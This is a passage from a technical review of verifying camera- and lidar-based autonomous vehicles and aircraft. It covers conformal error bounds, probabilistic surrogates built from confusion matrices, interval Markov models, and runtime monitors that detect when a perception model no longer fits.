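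Suppose the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 metres to the right of the centre line and points at least 11.66 degrees to the right. It must turn left, because going straight would take it off the taxiway and turning further right would take its heading past 35 degrees. The controller turns left for three of the nine estimates. One of these three places the aircraft in the middle of the taxiway, pointing right. That position is wrong, but the estimate meets the requirement because the command is still correct. Engineers can test a network against such a requirement using individual labelled images.

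The assumption also stays small. With three position ranges, it has 7 states, while the combined model of controller and aircraft has 99. With 101 position ranges, it has 301 states, while the combined model has 92,709, and calculating the assumption takes 82 seconds. Retraining the network doesn't change the assumption, because the calculation doesn't use the network.

Someone must still show that the real camera and network satisfy the assumption, and Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a formal proof of this infeasible. They also derived a stricter version that refers only to the estimates, which a monitor can check without knowing the true state. Using error rates from 11,108 images, they calculated that the probability of violating this version approached 1 for both of the networks they tested as the number of steps grew. A violation does not always mean that the aircraft is in danger,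 but a network that keeps violating the stricter version will often trigger the monitor. The model of the aircraft is also very coarse. For example, an aircraft in the middle range that points right and goes straight always moves to the right-hand range in one step, while a real one might stay in the middle range.

### Error bounds from a calibration sample

Conformal prediction turns a sample of recorded errors into a bound with a stated probability. It requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. Suppose that engineers record N drives and note the largest perception error in each. For a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − α, they sort these N values and take number

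k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up.

For example, if the three largest values from 19 drives are 1.1, 1.2 and 1.6 metres, a 90% bound has k = 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th value is 1.2 metres. If the next drive comes from the same source, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the order. The probability that it takes one of the first 18, and so is at most 1.2 metres, is 18/20, or 90%. A 95% bound uses the 19th value, 1.6 metres. A 99% bound would need a 20th value, so 19 drives are too few. It requires at least 99 drives, and a bound that fails in at most one drive in a million requires at least 999,999.

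The stated probability is also an average over the samples the engineers might have drawn. With 19 drives, the bound has about an 8% chance of holding for fewer than 80% of later drives. Larger samples reduce this risk.

Engineers calculate the bound from the largest error in each drive because the proof requires the bound to hold at every step. They could instead calculate a separate bound for each step and divide α among the steps. With 90 steps and α = 5%, each step would need a confidence of about 99.94%, and the smallest usable sample would be 1,799 drives.

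Once engineers have a bound for whole drives, they can use it as M in an ordinary reachability proof. If the proof succeeds with a 95% bound, at least 95% of drives are safe. The proof guarantees nothing about the remaining 5%, although many of those drives may be safe too.

### Bounds that depend on the state

A conformal bound that uses the same value for every state has the same weakness as a single radius. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the states into regions and calculates a bound for each. With M regions, each bound must hold with probability 1 − α/M so that together they hold with probability 1 − α. Using more regions lets the bounds follow the errors more closely, but each bound then needs a higher confidence level, such as 99.3% for seven regions and α = 5%.

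A search algorithm sets the boundaries between the regions. It gives more weight to states that the vehicle visits often and to early steps, because an error allowed early in a run enlarges every later reachable set.

The test problem is the "mountain car", a standard exercise in which a weak car has to swing back and forth in a valley to climb a hill. A network estimates the car's position, which spans 1.8 units, from a deliberately blurred image. The table gives the width of the largest reachable set over 90 steps, with 95% confidence.

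| Error bound | Largest reachable set | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| One for all positions | 0.939 | 1,066 s |
| One for each time step | 0.225 | 1,044 s |
| Two regions, chosen by search | 0.456 | 2,405 s |
| Seven regions of equal size | 0.203 | 9,745 s |
| Seven regions, chosen by search | 0.115 | 5,249 s |

With a single bound, the reachable set at its widest covered more than half of the track. Using the seven chosen regions reduced its width by 88%, to about half the width given by the best earlier approach, which varies the bound over time. The computation took five times as long because the verifier has to split every reachable set that crosses a boundary between regions.

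How much regions improve on time-based bounds depends on the system. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* reports later results by the same group, with a better-tuned version of the time-based approach. On the mountain car, regions reduced the summed widths of the reachable sets over all steps by 21%, from 5.508 to 4.360. On a simulated racing car with a 21-ray lidar, they reduced the total area of the reachable sets by only 0.5%, from 2.469 to 2.456 square metres, and the proven distance from the walls rose from about 20 to 21 centimetres. The blur made the mountain car's errors vary sharply with position, which favours regions. The racing car's errors were largest near the corner, which it reaches at a similar time in every run, so time-based bounds can describe them almost as well.

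### When later drives differ from the calibration drives

Conformal prediction assumes that the calibration drives and the new drive are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent drives with the same vehicle and controller, under the same range of conditions, meet this assumption. Frames from a single drive don't, which is another reason to use one value per drive.

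Real driving can violate the assumption that conditions in later use match those during calibration. The weather changes with the seasons, lenses wear, and a company may expand to a new city or change the controller. Waite and colleagues assume that the same controller produced all the drives, and they leave other controllers and the step from simulation to reality to future work. Their network was trained without blurred images, but this doesn't affect the guarantee, because the calibration images had the same blur as the test images.

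A modest shift in driving conditions can make an error bound fail more often than its stated rate. Suppose a bound estimated from dry-day data holds on 90% of dry drives but fails on 60% of rainy ones, and it rains on one drive in five. The bound then fails on 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20% of all drives, twice the stated rate.

Even with a representative sample, the guarantee is only an average over all conditions. If 10% of drives are at night, a 90% bound can hold on every daytime drive and fail on every night drive. Dividing the states by position doesn't prevent this, because the state doesn't include lighting. Engineers can calibrate a separate bound for night drives, but a 99% bound for rainy nights would require at least 99 drives on rainy nights.

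## Can perception be replaced by measured probabilities of error?

An error bound treats all permitted errors alike, however rare they are. A probabilistic surrogate instead uses their frequencies, which engineers measure by counting errors on images with known ground truth.

### From counted errors to a Markov chain

Suppose engineers test a detector on 1,000 images with an obstacle and 1,000 without. The results form a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the detector gave each output for each true situation.

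| True situation | Output "obstacle" | Output "clear" |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 900 | 100 |
| Clear road | 50 | 950 |

Dividing each count by the total of its row gives the surrogate's probabilities. If C(s, ŝ) is the number of images with true state s and estimate ŝ, then

α(s, ŝ) = C(s, ŝ) / (total of row s)

The detector therefore misses an obstacle with probability 0.1 and raises a false alarm with probability 0.05.

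Engineers then build a Markov chain, a model of random steps in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. For each state s and each estimate ŝ, they work out the controller's command and the resulting state s′. They then add the perception probability α(s, ŝ), the only part of the model that comes from data, to the probability of moving from s to s′.

A program called a probabilistic model checker, such as PRISM or Storm, then calculates the probability q(s) of a crash from each state. It sets q to 1 for a crash and to 0 for a car that has stopped safely, and solves

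q(s) = sum over all s′ of P(s, s′)·q(s′)

where P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′. Suppose that the car receives three images while it can still stop, and that one detection makes it brake to a standstill. With one image left, q = 0.1. With two left, q = 0.1·0.1 = 0.01, and with three, q = 0.001. On a clear road, the same detector causes a needless stop with probability 1 − 0.95³, or 14%.

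The size of the chain depends on the number of states and estimates, not on the size of the network. But the probabilities come from the images in the test set, and Mitra and colleagues stress that those images must reflect the conditions in which the vehicle operates.

### Stopping for a pedestrian

*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) applies this method to a car on a road of 65 cells. The car must stop in cell 56 if a pedestrian is waiting beside cell 57, and must not stop if there is another object or nothing there. The car's speed is a whole number of cells per step and can change by at most one per step. The controller plans a stop when perception reports a pedestrian, slows to speed 1 when it reports another object, and speeds up when it reports nothing.

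In the example matrix, perception recognises a pedestrian with probability 10/15, mistakes the pedestrian for another object with probability 2/15, and reports an empty place with probability 3/15. A car with a top speed of 1 can stop in one step, so the outcome depends on one decision, and the car stops correctly with probability 10/15, or 67%.

A car that starts in cell 1 at speed 10 needs all 55 cells to stop, because 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55. It must therefore slow down at every step. In the first nine steps, "pedestrian" and "other object" both make it slow down, but in the last step only "pedestrian" makes it stop. The probability of a correct stop is

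(12/15)⁹ · (10/15) ≈ 0.0895

or about 9%. The paper prints 0.895, which is a slip of the decimal point. The same detector thus gives a success rate of 67% or 9% depending on the car's speed, which its accuracy alone would never reveal.

Badithela and colleagues also varied the balance between a detector's recall, the share of pedestrians it recognises, and its precision, the share of its "pedestrian" reports that are correct. Raising recall while lowering precision made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop for nothing. The specification forbids needless stops, so maximising either measure alone could not satisfy all of it.

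A single matrix also leaves out distance. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, compiled a separate matrix for every 10 metres of distance. They also counted whether the detector found any pedestrian in a frame instead of counting each person, because the car stops even if the detector finds only one of three waiting pedestrians.

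In front-camera images from 85 nuScenes drives, YOLOv3, a widely used detector, found 31 of the 152 pedestrians within 10 metres (20%). In the 81 frames where pedestrians were the only labelled objects at that distance, it found at least one pedestrian in 22 (27%). The calculated probability that the car met its specification was only about 20% at a top speed of 1, and lower at higher speeds. At low speeds, using separate matrices for each distance instead of a single matrix roughly doubled this probability.

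The researchers attribute the poor result partly to using one camera, a detector trained on other images, and no tracking from frame to frame. With randomly generated matrices in which the detector recognised more than 99% of pedestrians, the probability of meeting the specification was close to 1. The published matrices contain no false alarms in 2,722 empty cases, but only because the researchers discarded detections that matched no labelled object. The analysis therefore can't show how often the car would stop at an empty crossing.

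Engineers can also start with a safety target and derive a requirement on the detector. Mitra and colleagues describe a tool, PACTI, which takes a minimum probability of safety for the whole system and calculates the conditions that the confusion matrix must satisfy. Other researchers use the measured probabilities to design the controller. The overview *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) gives as examples mobile robots and a system that manages a driver's attention in a partly automated car.

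### Keeping an aircraft on the taxiway

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, took their matrix from TaxiNet, a network Boeing developed for an experimental system that steers aircraft along taxiways by camera. They divided the aircraft's position into five ranges and its heading into three, and counted TaxiNet's errors on 11,108 images.

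| True heading | Images | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

TaxiNet's errors are lopsided. It often estimates that an aircraft pointing straight ahead is pointing left, and the controller responds by steering right. For an aircraft on the centre line and pointing straight, the published probabilities for position and heading together give a 26.6% chance that it wrongly turns right. The aircraft then points right and has a 3.7% chance of turning further right at the next step. In this coarse model, two right turns in a row take the heading past its 35-degree limit. The probability of this sequence is 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%, which is nearly all the risk of exceeding the limit within two steps.

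To reduce such errors, Păsăreanu and colleagues added a run-time guard, a check that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. They used 5,554 other images to find patterns of network activity associated with errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image produces such a pattern, the system discards the image and takes another. After ten rejections in a row, the system aborts.

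The guard accepted 9,125 of the 11,108 images, or 82.1%. On the accepted images, the share of correct position estimates rose from 62.4% to 65.8%, and the share of correct heading estimates from 70% to 76%. The risk in the two-step example falls more sharply, from about 1% to 0.43%, because an error has to happen twice.

The calculated risk of aborting is less convincing. The probability of ten rejections in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million, if the images are independent, but nearly 18% if a lasting condition such as glare causes all ten.

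The probabilities in the matrix are also only estimates from a finite number of images. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore used the tool FACT to turn the counts into a confidence interval for the probability of failure. PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds to calculate a single figure for 30 steps, but FACT could not analyse more than four steps within two hours. Even for four steps, the researchers had to leave out every error that never occurred in the data. For example, TaxiNet never estimated "right" for an aircraft pointing left, but 2,101 images without this error are still consistent with a rate of up to 0.14% at 95% confidence. In the one case where they could run FACT both ways, leaving out the unseen errors made very little difference.

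### A confidence interval for each stretch of road

A chain built from a confusion matrix can be wrong even if the test images are representative, because the measured rates contain sampling error and each rate is an average over a range of states. Păsăreanu and colleagues addressed the sampling error for short runs, but not the variation within a range. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland and colleagues allow for both. They build the surrogate for their braking car in three steps.

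1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins, for example of 5 metres.
2. In each bin, count the detections and calculate a confidence interval for the detection probability.
3. Widen each interval to allow for changes in the detection probability within the bin.

Step 2 uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, which contains the true probability at least as often as its confidence level promises. Suppose that the detector finds the obstacle in all 100 frames recorded in one bin. If its miss rate is m, the probability of this result is (1 − m)¹⁰⁰. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so its upper end is the value of m for which

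(1 − m)¹⁰⁰ = 0.025

which gives m = 3.6%. A perfect score over 100 frames therefore still allows the detector to miss the obstacle in one frame out of 28.

All the intervals must hold at once, as with separate error bounds for several regions, so Cleaveland and colleagues divide the permitted 5% probability of failure by the number of bins. With 20 bins, each interval may fail with a probability of at most 0.25%, or 0.125% on each side. The equation becomes (1 − m)¹⁰⁰ = 0.00125, and the upper limit on the miss rate rises to 6.5%.

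Step 3 is necessary because these intervals describe only the average in a bin. In one of the experiments, the true detection probability at a distance of x metres is

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.1·(x − 35)))

This is a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 1 towards 0. It gives 0.62 at 30 metres and 0.50 at 35 metres, so the probability falls by 0.12 within one 5-metre bin. If engineers record 1,000 frames spread evenly over the bin and the detector finds the obstacle in 562, the interval from step 2 (with 20 bins) runs from about 0.51 to 0.61. This interval contains the average probability over the bin but excludes the true values at both ends.

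Nobody knows the true curve for a real detector, so Cleaveland and colleagues fit a logistic curve to all the data and calculate how much it changes within each bin. They subtract this amount from the lower end of the interval and add it to the upper end. In the example, the interval becomes 0.39 to 0.73, which includes every true value in the bin. They use the full change on both sides because the recorded frames may lie mostly at one end of the bin, which would pull the average towards that end.

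Wider bins contain more frames each, which narrows their confidence intervals, and the permitted 5% is divided among fewer bins. However, the detection probability changes more within each bin, so step 3 requires more widening.

### Checking a model with intervals

The result is an interval Markov decision process, a model of random steps in which each probability is known only to lie within an interval. To allow for rounding, the model checker considers all the neighbouring cells that the car's exact position and speed could lead to.

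For each state, PRISM calculates the lowest possible probability V(s) of staying safe. If the car moves to s_d after a detection and to s_m after a miss, then

V(s) = the minimum, over p from l to u, of p·V(s_d) + (1 − p)·V(s_m)

where l and u are the ends of the detection interval for that bin. Where rounding allows several next cells, PRISM uses the worst one. The expression is linear in p, so its minimum always lies at l or u. A second calculation with maxima gives the highest possible probability.

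The widened intervals can make the final range very wide. Suppose the car receives three images between 30 and 35 metres and needs only one detection. With the true curve, the probability of missing all three lies between 0.38³ and 0.50³, or 5% and 13%. With the interval from 0.39 to 0.73 for the probability of detection, it lies between 0.27³ and 0.61³, or 2% and 23%.

### The braking experiments

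In both of Cleaveland and colleagues' experiments, the car starts 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second and must stay more than 5 metres from it. The controller brakes lightly or fully depending on the time to collision and on how much room the car has beyond its stopping distance. The controller has no memory, so it releases the brakes whenever the detector misses the obstacle in a frame.

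One experiment replaced the detector with random draws from the logistic curve given above, where the detection probability is 18% at 50 metres and rises to 73% at 25 metres. In the other experiment, YOLO11, a more recent YOLO detector, processed images of a red Toyota Prius in the driving simulator CARLA. The data for this surrogate were 181,000 frames from 500 approaches at 6 metres per second. The 500 test runs with the braking controller gave a safety probability of 34% (95% confidence interval 30% to 38%).

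The table shows whether the calculated range for the safety probability contained the value from the test runs.

| Surrogate | Random draws | YOLO11 in CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rate in each bin, no interval | Only with very narrow bins | Never |
| Confidence interval without widening | Only with very narrow bins | Only with narrow bins |
| Confidence interval of the fitted curve | Almost the same result as with the true probabilities | Not with narrow bins |
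| Full method | With every bin width | With every bin width |

Cleaveland and colleagues conclude that the simpler surrogates are not conservative, by which they mean that even the lowest safety probability in the model can be higher than the real one. A developer who relied on such a figure would overestimate the car's safety.

The fitted curve did well with the random draws because the true probabilities followed a logistic curve exactly, whereas with YOLO11 they didn't. The curve's confidence interval is narrow because there are so many frames, but it only accounts for uncertainty about which logistic curve fits best, not about whether a logistic curve is the right shape.

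The full method was reliable but produced wide ranges, especially with wide bins. In the experiment with random draws, the researchers also tried adding only part of the widening. With 70% of it, the range still contained the true value, so this case didn't need the full amount, although the theorem that supports the method requires it.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem by Cleaveland and colleagues guarantees, with the chosen confidence, that the real safety probability lies in the calculated range. It requires a correct model of the controller and the car's motion, and it makes three assumptions about perception that the experiments only partly test.

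The method assumes that the fitted curve changes at least as much within each bin as the true detection probability does. The curve's height can be wrong, because the method uses only the amount of change. But a smooth curve can miss a local dip. Suppose the detector follows the curve given above, except that a reflection lowers its detection probability to 0.5 over half a metre in the bin from 15 to 20 metres. The average in that bin falls only from about 0.85 to 0.81, and the fitted curve adds a widening of about 0.06. With several thousand frames, the lower end of the interval stays above 0.7, so the model excludes the dip. Cleaveland and colleagues write that the assumption "has been largely upheld" in their case studies and leave a theoretical investigation to future work. The random draws satisfy the assumption by construction, so only the CARLA experiment tests it at all.

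Detection must also depend only on the modelled state, here the distance. The CARLA experiment tests this for speed, because the vehicle approached the obstacle much more slowly during data collection than at the start of the test runs, and the range still contained the measured value. It doesn't test the effect of the obstacle's colour or shape, since every run used the same red car. A detector that works less well on grey cars would need separate intervals for them, just as a new environment requires new data.

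Finally, the theorem assumes that frames are independent given the state. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) argues that safety analyses should allow for errors shared between neighbouring frames unless there are strong reasons not to. The model checker requires only a weaker condition than independence, that the probability of a detection, given the run so far, stays within the interval for the current bin. Moderate dependence between frames can meet this condition, but an obstacle that the detector never recognises can't, because its detection probability is zero in every frame.

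The confidence intervals in step 2 also assume that the frames are independent. The 181,000 frames come from only 500 approaches, and a 5-metre bin contains about 4,300 of them, eight or nine from each approach. If all of an approach's frames in a bin gave the same result, the bin would contain only 500 independent observations, and its confidence interval would have to be about three times as wide.

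The random draws are independent by design. In CARLA, the test runs agree with the calculated range, as they would if frames were independent, but the range is wide enough that they could also agree if frames were somewhat dependent. Engineers could test independence more directly with the 500 recorded approaches, by measuring how often the detector misses the obstacle in, say, five consecutive frames and comparing that frequency with the product of the five miss rates.

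## How can one tell that the model no longer fits the road?

A surrogate built from data describes perception in the places and conditions where the data was collected. Before a vehicle moves to a new city, engineers can test the old surrogate on recordings from that city labeled with the ground truth. During a drive the vehicle has no ground truth, so it must rely on indirect signs that the surrogate's assumptions have failed.

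### Testing an old model on new data

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) combines a safety proof with a test of whether the proof still applies in a new environment. The method has three steps.

1. Build the model. Divide the states into tiles, record estimates in each tile in the old environment, and turn them into an interval Markov decision process.
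2. Bound the risk. A model checker calculates the lowest probability of success that the intervals allow.
3. Test the fit. Record estimates in the new environment and calculate how probable it is that the new error probabilities lie inside the old intervals.

The third step starts from the belief that all error probabilities are equally likely and updates this belief with the new data. For example, the old model might put a detector's probability of finding an obstacle between 0.85 and 0.95.

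| Detections in the new environment | Probability that the true rate lies between 0.85 and 0.95 |
|---|---|
| No data | 10% |
| 9 of 10 | 41% |
| 90 of 100 | 89% |
| 70 of 100 | below 0.01% |
| 100 of 100 | 0.6% |

The detection rate is 90% in both the second and third rows, but ten frames are too few to confirm that the model fits. In the last row, the model fails the test because the detector has improved and its detection rate is now too high for the interval. A low figure therefore means that the proof no longer applies, though the vehicle may still be safe.

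The result is a nested claim that, with confidence 1 − γ, the vehicle succeeds in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β. Here 1 − β is a lower bound on the share of drives that succeed, such as 69 in 100 on average, and 1 − γ is how sure the engineers can be that this bound holds. If the confidence is 70%, there is a 30% chance that the model doesn't fit, and in that case the proof gives no bound on safety.

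### Two case studies

In the first case study by Peper and colleagues, a simulated agent crosses a square field from (0, 0) to a goal at (10, 10). It knows its own position but receives a noisy estimate of the goal's. It must come within 2 units of the goal in 100 steps without hitting the barriers at x = 12 and y = 12. The researchers divided the field into 576 tiles and recorded 200 estimates in each. At a confidence level of 95%, the lowest probability of success was 0.69 from the starting corner and 0.84 from (7.5, 7.5).

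They then collected 1,000 runs for each test of the fit.

| Environment | Actual success rate | Confidence that the old model fits |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (four data sets) | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
| Goal estimates shifted by 2.45 to 3.00 units (ten environments) | 50.5% down to 2.5% | 0.0000 |

The test separated the two groups perfectly, but every shift was greater than the 2-unit radius of the goal, so an agent that goes exactly where the estimate points will miss. The researchers left out smaller shifts, the borderline cases where engineers would need the test most, because they could not establish whether those environments lay outside the model.

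The other case study is the mountain car, again with noisy images. The model has 1,008 tiles with 100 images each. The lowest probability of reaching the top within 200 steps was 0.9991, which occurred for two starting states. In both, the car is already on the last slope at or near its top speed, three or four steps from the goal. The researchers tested the fit with 50 new runs at the same noise level, so this case study doesn't show whether the method would detect a change.

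The size of the tiles also strongly affects the safety bound. In a separate comparison on the goal-reaching task, reducing the tiles from 1 unit to 0.5 raised the bound from 0.036 to 0.9998, while the confidence in the fit fell from 0.464 to 0.406. A bound close to zero may therefore result from a coarse grid rather than poor perception.

### What the confidence figure leaves out

The figures of 0.65 to 0.78 are medians over the tiles. Peper and colleagues chose the median because a few tiles with little data would otherwise pull the result down. But nearly half the tiles could fit badly without affecting the median, and those might be the tiles next to an obstacle.

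The theorem behind the nested claim requires the new system to lie inside the model in every tile. The method calculates the fit of each tile independently, so the probability that all tiles fit is the product of their individual probabilities. Even at 99% per tile, the product for 576 tiles is 0.3%. The median therefore can't serve as the confidence in the nested claim, although it may be a useful warning sign. The original model has a similar problem, because its 95% confidence applies to each tile separately.

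More data would narrow the uncertainty in each tile, but only for the conditions in the recordings. If the recordings from the old and new environments include no rain, a good fit provides no evidence about whether the model is accurate in rain. The test also compares error rates without checking whether errors persist from frame to frame.

The test also needs ground truth from the new environment. Mitra and colleagues note that such data are easy to obtain in simulation but expensive on the road, and suggest research into combining large simulated data sets with small real ones.

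### Working back from the estimate

Mitra and colleagues point out that a vehicle can't check during a drive whether an estimate falls within the contract M(s), because the check requires the true state s, which the vehicle doesn't know. Suppose a contract allows distance errors of 10% and the network estimates 30 metres. The estimate satisfies the contract if the true distance is 28 metres and violates it if the true distance is 20 metres, but the vehicle receives the same estimate in both cases.

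An inverse perception contract gives the set of true states that could have produced an estimate. If errors are at most 10% of the true distance, an estimate of 30 metres means the obstacle is between 27.3 and 33.3 metres away, and a cautious controller acts on the shorter distance. But if the obstacle is really 20 metres away and the network has overestimated by 50%, the calculation still gives 27.3 to 33.3 metres. The inverse contract lets the vehicle allow for the expected errors, but it doesn't show when the contract has failed.

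Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, trained a neural network for a real quadcopter drone that has to find a landing pad by camera. For each estimate of the pad's position, the network outputs an ellipsoid that should contain the true position. The training penalises ellipsoids that miss the true position or are unnecessarily large. Most of the perception error came from a time lag between the camera and the system that tracked the drone.

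If the ellipsoid fits in a box of 10 × 10 × 5 centimetres, the drone lands. Otherwise it flies closer and takes another measurement. The drone landed correctly in all ten runs, while the same procedure with a tiny fixed ellipsoid failed in nine of ten. However, Sun and colleagues do not guarantee that a new measurement will be more accurate than the last.

The researchers also changed the size of the camera's image buffer, which increases the lag. The share of ellipsoids that missed the true position rose from 0.19% with the setting used in training to 11.05% with the largest buffer. They could measure this because a motion-capture system recorded the true position. Outside the laboratory, a software update could cause the same change without anyone noticing.

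### Acting on the riskiest possible state

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* applies the idea to a simulated car that follows another and keeps to its lane. A network trained on 5,000 pairs of true and estimated states produces a set of possible states, and the controller acts on the riskiest one. The tests combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. Without the correction, all nine scenarios in clear weather were safe and all 45 in rain and fog were unsafe. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe and lengthened the drives by only 2.8% on average.

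The paper attributes the other 12 failures to true states that were outside the computed set. In a separate check, the set contained the true state for 91.2% of the test data. Nine of the 12 failures occurred with one controller, and none with another that drove on the same roads in the same weather.

The safety theorem requires that any command that is safe in the riskiest state is also safe in the less risky ones. This is reasonable for the distance to the car ahead if nobody is following closely. It is doubtful for lane keeping, because the car may be near either edge of the lane, and steering away from the left edge is the wrong response if the car is actually near the right one.

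### Monitors that use only estimates

The stricter condition that Păsăreanu and colleagues derived for their taxiing aircraft does not require the true state, so a monitor can check it from the sequence of estimates alone.

This works because the aircraft in the model starts in a known state and each command has exactly one result, so the sequence of estimates determines the commands, and the commands determine the true state. The monitor is in effect a form of dead reckoning, the method of working out a position from past movements.

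A real aircraft also drifts with the wind and the slope of the taxiway. If several true states are possible after each command, the monitor must reject every estimate that is dangerous in any of them. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that removing information about the true state can only make the monitor's condition stricter. In the worst case, no sequence of estimates guarantees safety, so the monitor rejects them all.

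### Operational domains and unfamiliar images

A vehicle can also check whether it is still in its operational design domain. Engineers can describe this domain in Scenic, a programming language for random scenes, by specifying, for example, the permitted range of weather, the types of road and where other vehicles may be. The vehicle cannot measure some of these quantities accurately during a drive, such as the exact positions of other vehicles. Mitra and colleagues describe a method by Torfah and colleagues that learns a monitor from the program using only the measurable quantities. The monitor predicts whether the vehicle is inside the domain or about to leave it. The researchers demonstrated it on autonomous driving and on aircraft taxiing and landing.

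Some conditions are easy to monitor. The vehicle can calculate the sun's altitude from its position and the time, so it can check whether the sun is too low without using the camera. But a domain monitor covers only the conditions that its designers listed. If they did not think of cars the same colour as traffic cones, the vehicle may meet one within its stated domain even though the surrogate does not cover that case.

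Detectors of unfamiliar input measure how much the current images or states differ from the training data, so they don't need such a list. Mitra and colleagues suggest combining these detectors with probabilistic surrogates, so that a safety figure comes with a warning in novel situations.

Unfamiliar input isn't necessarily dangerous. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* gives an example with a pole balanced on a moving cart. When the researchers changed gravity or the pole's length and mass, the motion often became very unlike the training data while the controller still kept the pole upright, so an alarm based on unfamiliarity would have stopped a working system.

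### Predicting crashes with missing lidar rays

The same study therefore uses a monitor that predicts danger directly. In one test, with the simulated F1/10 car, a network predicts the car's next five positions from its last five, and the monitor calculates how far the car will stay from the walls. It subtracts a safety margin from that distance and raises an alarm if the result is below 0.3 metres.

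The margin adapts during the drive. After each step in which the prediction turns out to be too optimistic by more than the margin, the monitor lowers a number δₜ, which increases the margin. After each other step it raises δₜ slightly. The rule is

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + 0.005·(0.1 − eₜ)

where eₜ is 1 for an error larger than the margin and 0 otherwise. An error lowers δₜ by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005, so the changes cancel out when one prediction in ten is wrong. This holds in the long run even if conditions change. Over the 200 steps of a full run, the theorem allows up to 20.5% of predictions to be too optimistic, or 41 steps, and these could all come just before a crash.

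The researchers also retrained the predictor on paths it had predicted badly. In the table, recall is the share of violations that the monitor predicted, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct. The warning time is at most five steps.

| Lidar fault | Monitor | Recall | Precision | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five rays missing | Prediction without a margin | 0.48 | 1.00 | 2.91 steps |
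| Five rays missing | Adaptive margin | 0.56 | 0.92 | 3.11 steps |
| Five rays missing | Adaptive margin and retraining | 0.94 | 0.76 | 4.75 steps |
| Random noise of up to 1.0 on the rays | Prediction without a margin | 0.79 | 0.97 | 4.02 steps |
| Random noise of up to 1.0 on the rays | Adaptive margin | 0.96 | 0.61 | 4.80 steps |
| Random noise of up to 1.0 on the rays | Adaptive margin and retraining | 0.98 | 0.79 | 4.89 steps |

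The recall of 0.94 is for a monitor that has already learned from runs with missing rays. When the fault first appears, the more relevant recall is 0.56, which means the monitor misses nearly half the violations. The study also assumes that the monitor knows the map and the car's true position without error. It shows that a monitor can predict the consequences of a lidar fault when given the true position, but doesn't address how a car would get that position.

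### Combining confidence in several assumptions

A proof depends on several assumptions, such as the set of starting states, the equations of motion and the sensor model. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, use a separate monitor for each assumption to estimate the probability that it holds, then combine these estimates. They first calibrate the monitors on recorded data, so that an assumption holds in about 80% of the cases where its monitor gives 0.8.

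If two assumptions hold independently with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, both hold with probability 0.72. If heavy rain tends to violate both at once, the true probability can be as high as 0.8, so multiplying gives a cautious estimate. But when sensors are redundant and one working sensor is enough, assuming independence can give too high an estimate. With the same two probabilities, the estimated chance that at least one sensor works is 0.98, but a shared cause of failure can reduce the true chance to 0.9. Ruchkin and colleagues warn that assuming independence may not be conservative when violations have a common cause.

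They tested the method on a mountain car and on a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the mountain car's two monitors scored 0.699 and 0.674 at predicting safety, and the product of their probabilities scored 0.784. For the underwater vehicle, the monitors scored 0.796 and 0.659, and the product scored 0.821. Averaging the probabilities was riskier than multiplying them. In its worst confidence range, the average overstated the mountain car's chance of safety by 0.47, compared with 0.18 for the product.

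Squaring the product makes it more cautious. For the underwater vehicle, this removed the overstatement on average but more than doubled the typical error. Ruchkin and colleagues treat false alarms as safe and missed alarms as unsafe. This makes sense for a vehicle that can stop anywhere, but needless braking on a road can cause a collision.

### What can the vehicle do after an alarm?

A monitor that checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of checks will raise 36 false alarms an hour. Engineers can require five alarms in a row before the vehicle reacts, which removes most isolated errors. But this rule delays a correct alarm by about half a second, and it doesn't help if glare causes a false alarm lasting several seconds.

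The delay matters more at road speeds than in a hallway. If the steps in the F1/10 study last a tenth of a second, as they do in the original car's controller, the best warnings come about half a second before the violation. A car at 20 metres per second travels 10 metres in that time, but needs 25 metres to stop when braking at 8 metres per second squared. An alarm for a stationary obstacle must therefore come at least 25 metres before the obstacle, and a monitor that needs half a second to decide must start at least 35 metres before it.

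Ruchkin and colleagues list three responses to an alarm: switching to a backup controller, carrying out a recovery manoeuvre and asking a person for help. A backup controller needs its own safety argument, which must not depend on the assumption that has just failed. If glare has made the camera unreliable, a backup that uses the same camera is no help. The backup must also take over in a state from which it can keep the vehicle safe, so the alarm has to come before the vehicle leaves the set of such states.

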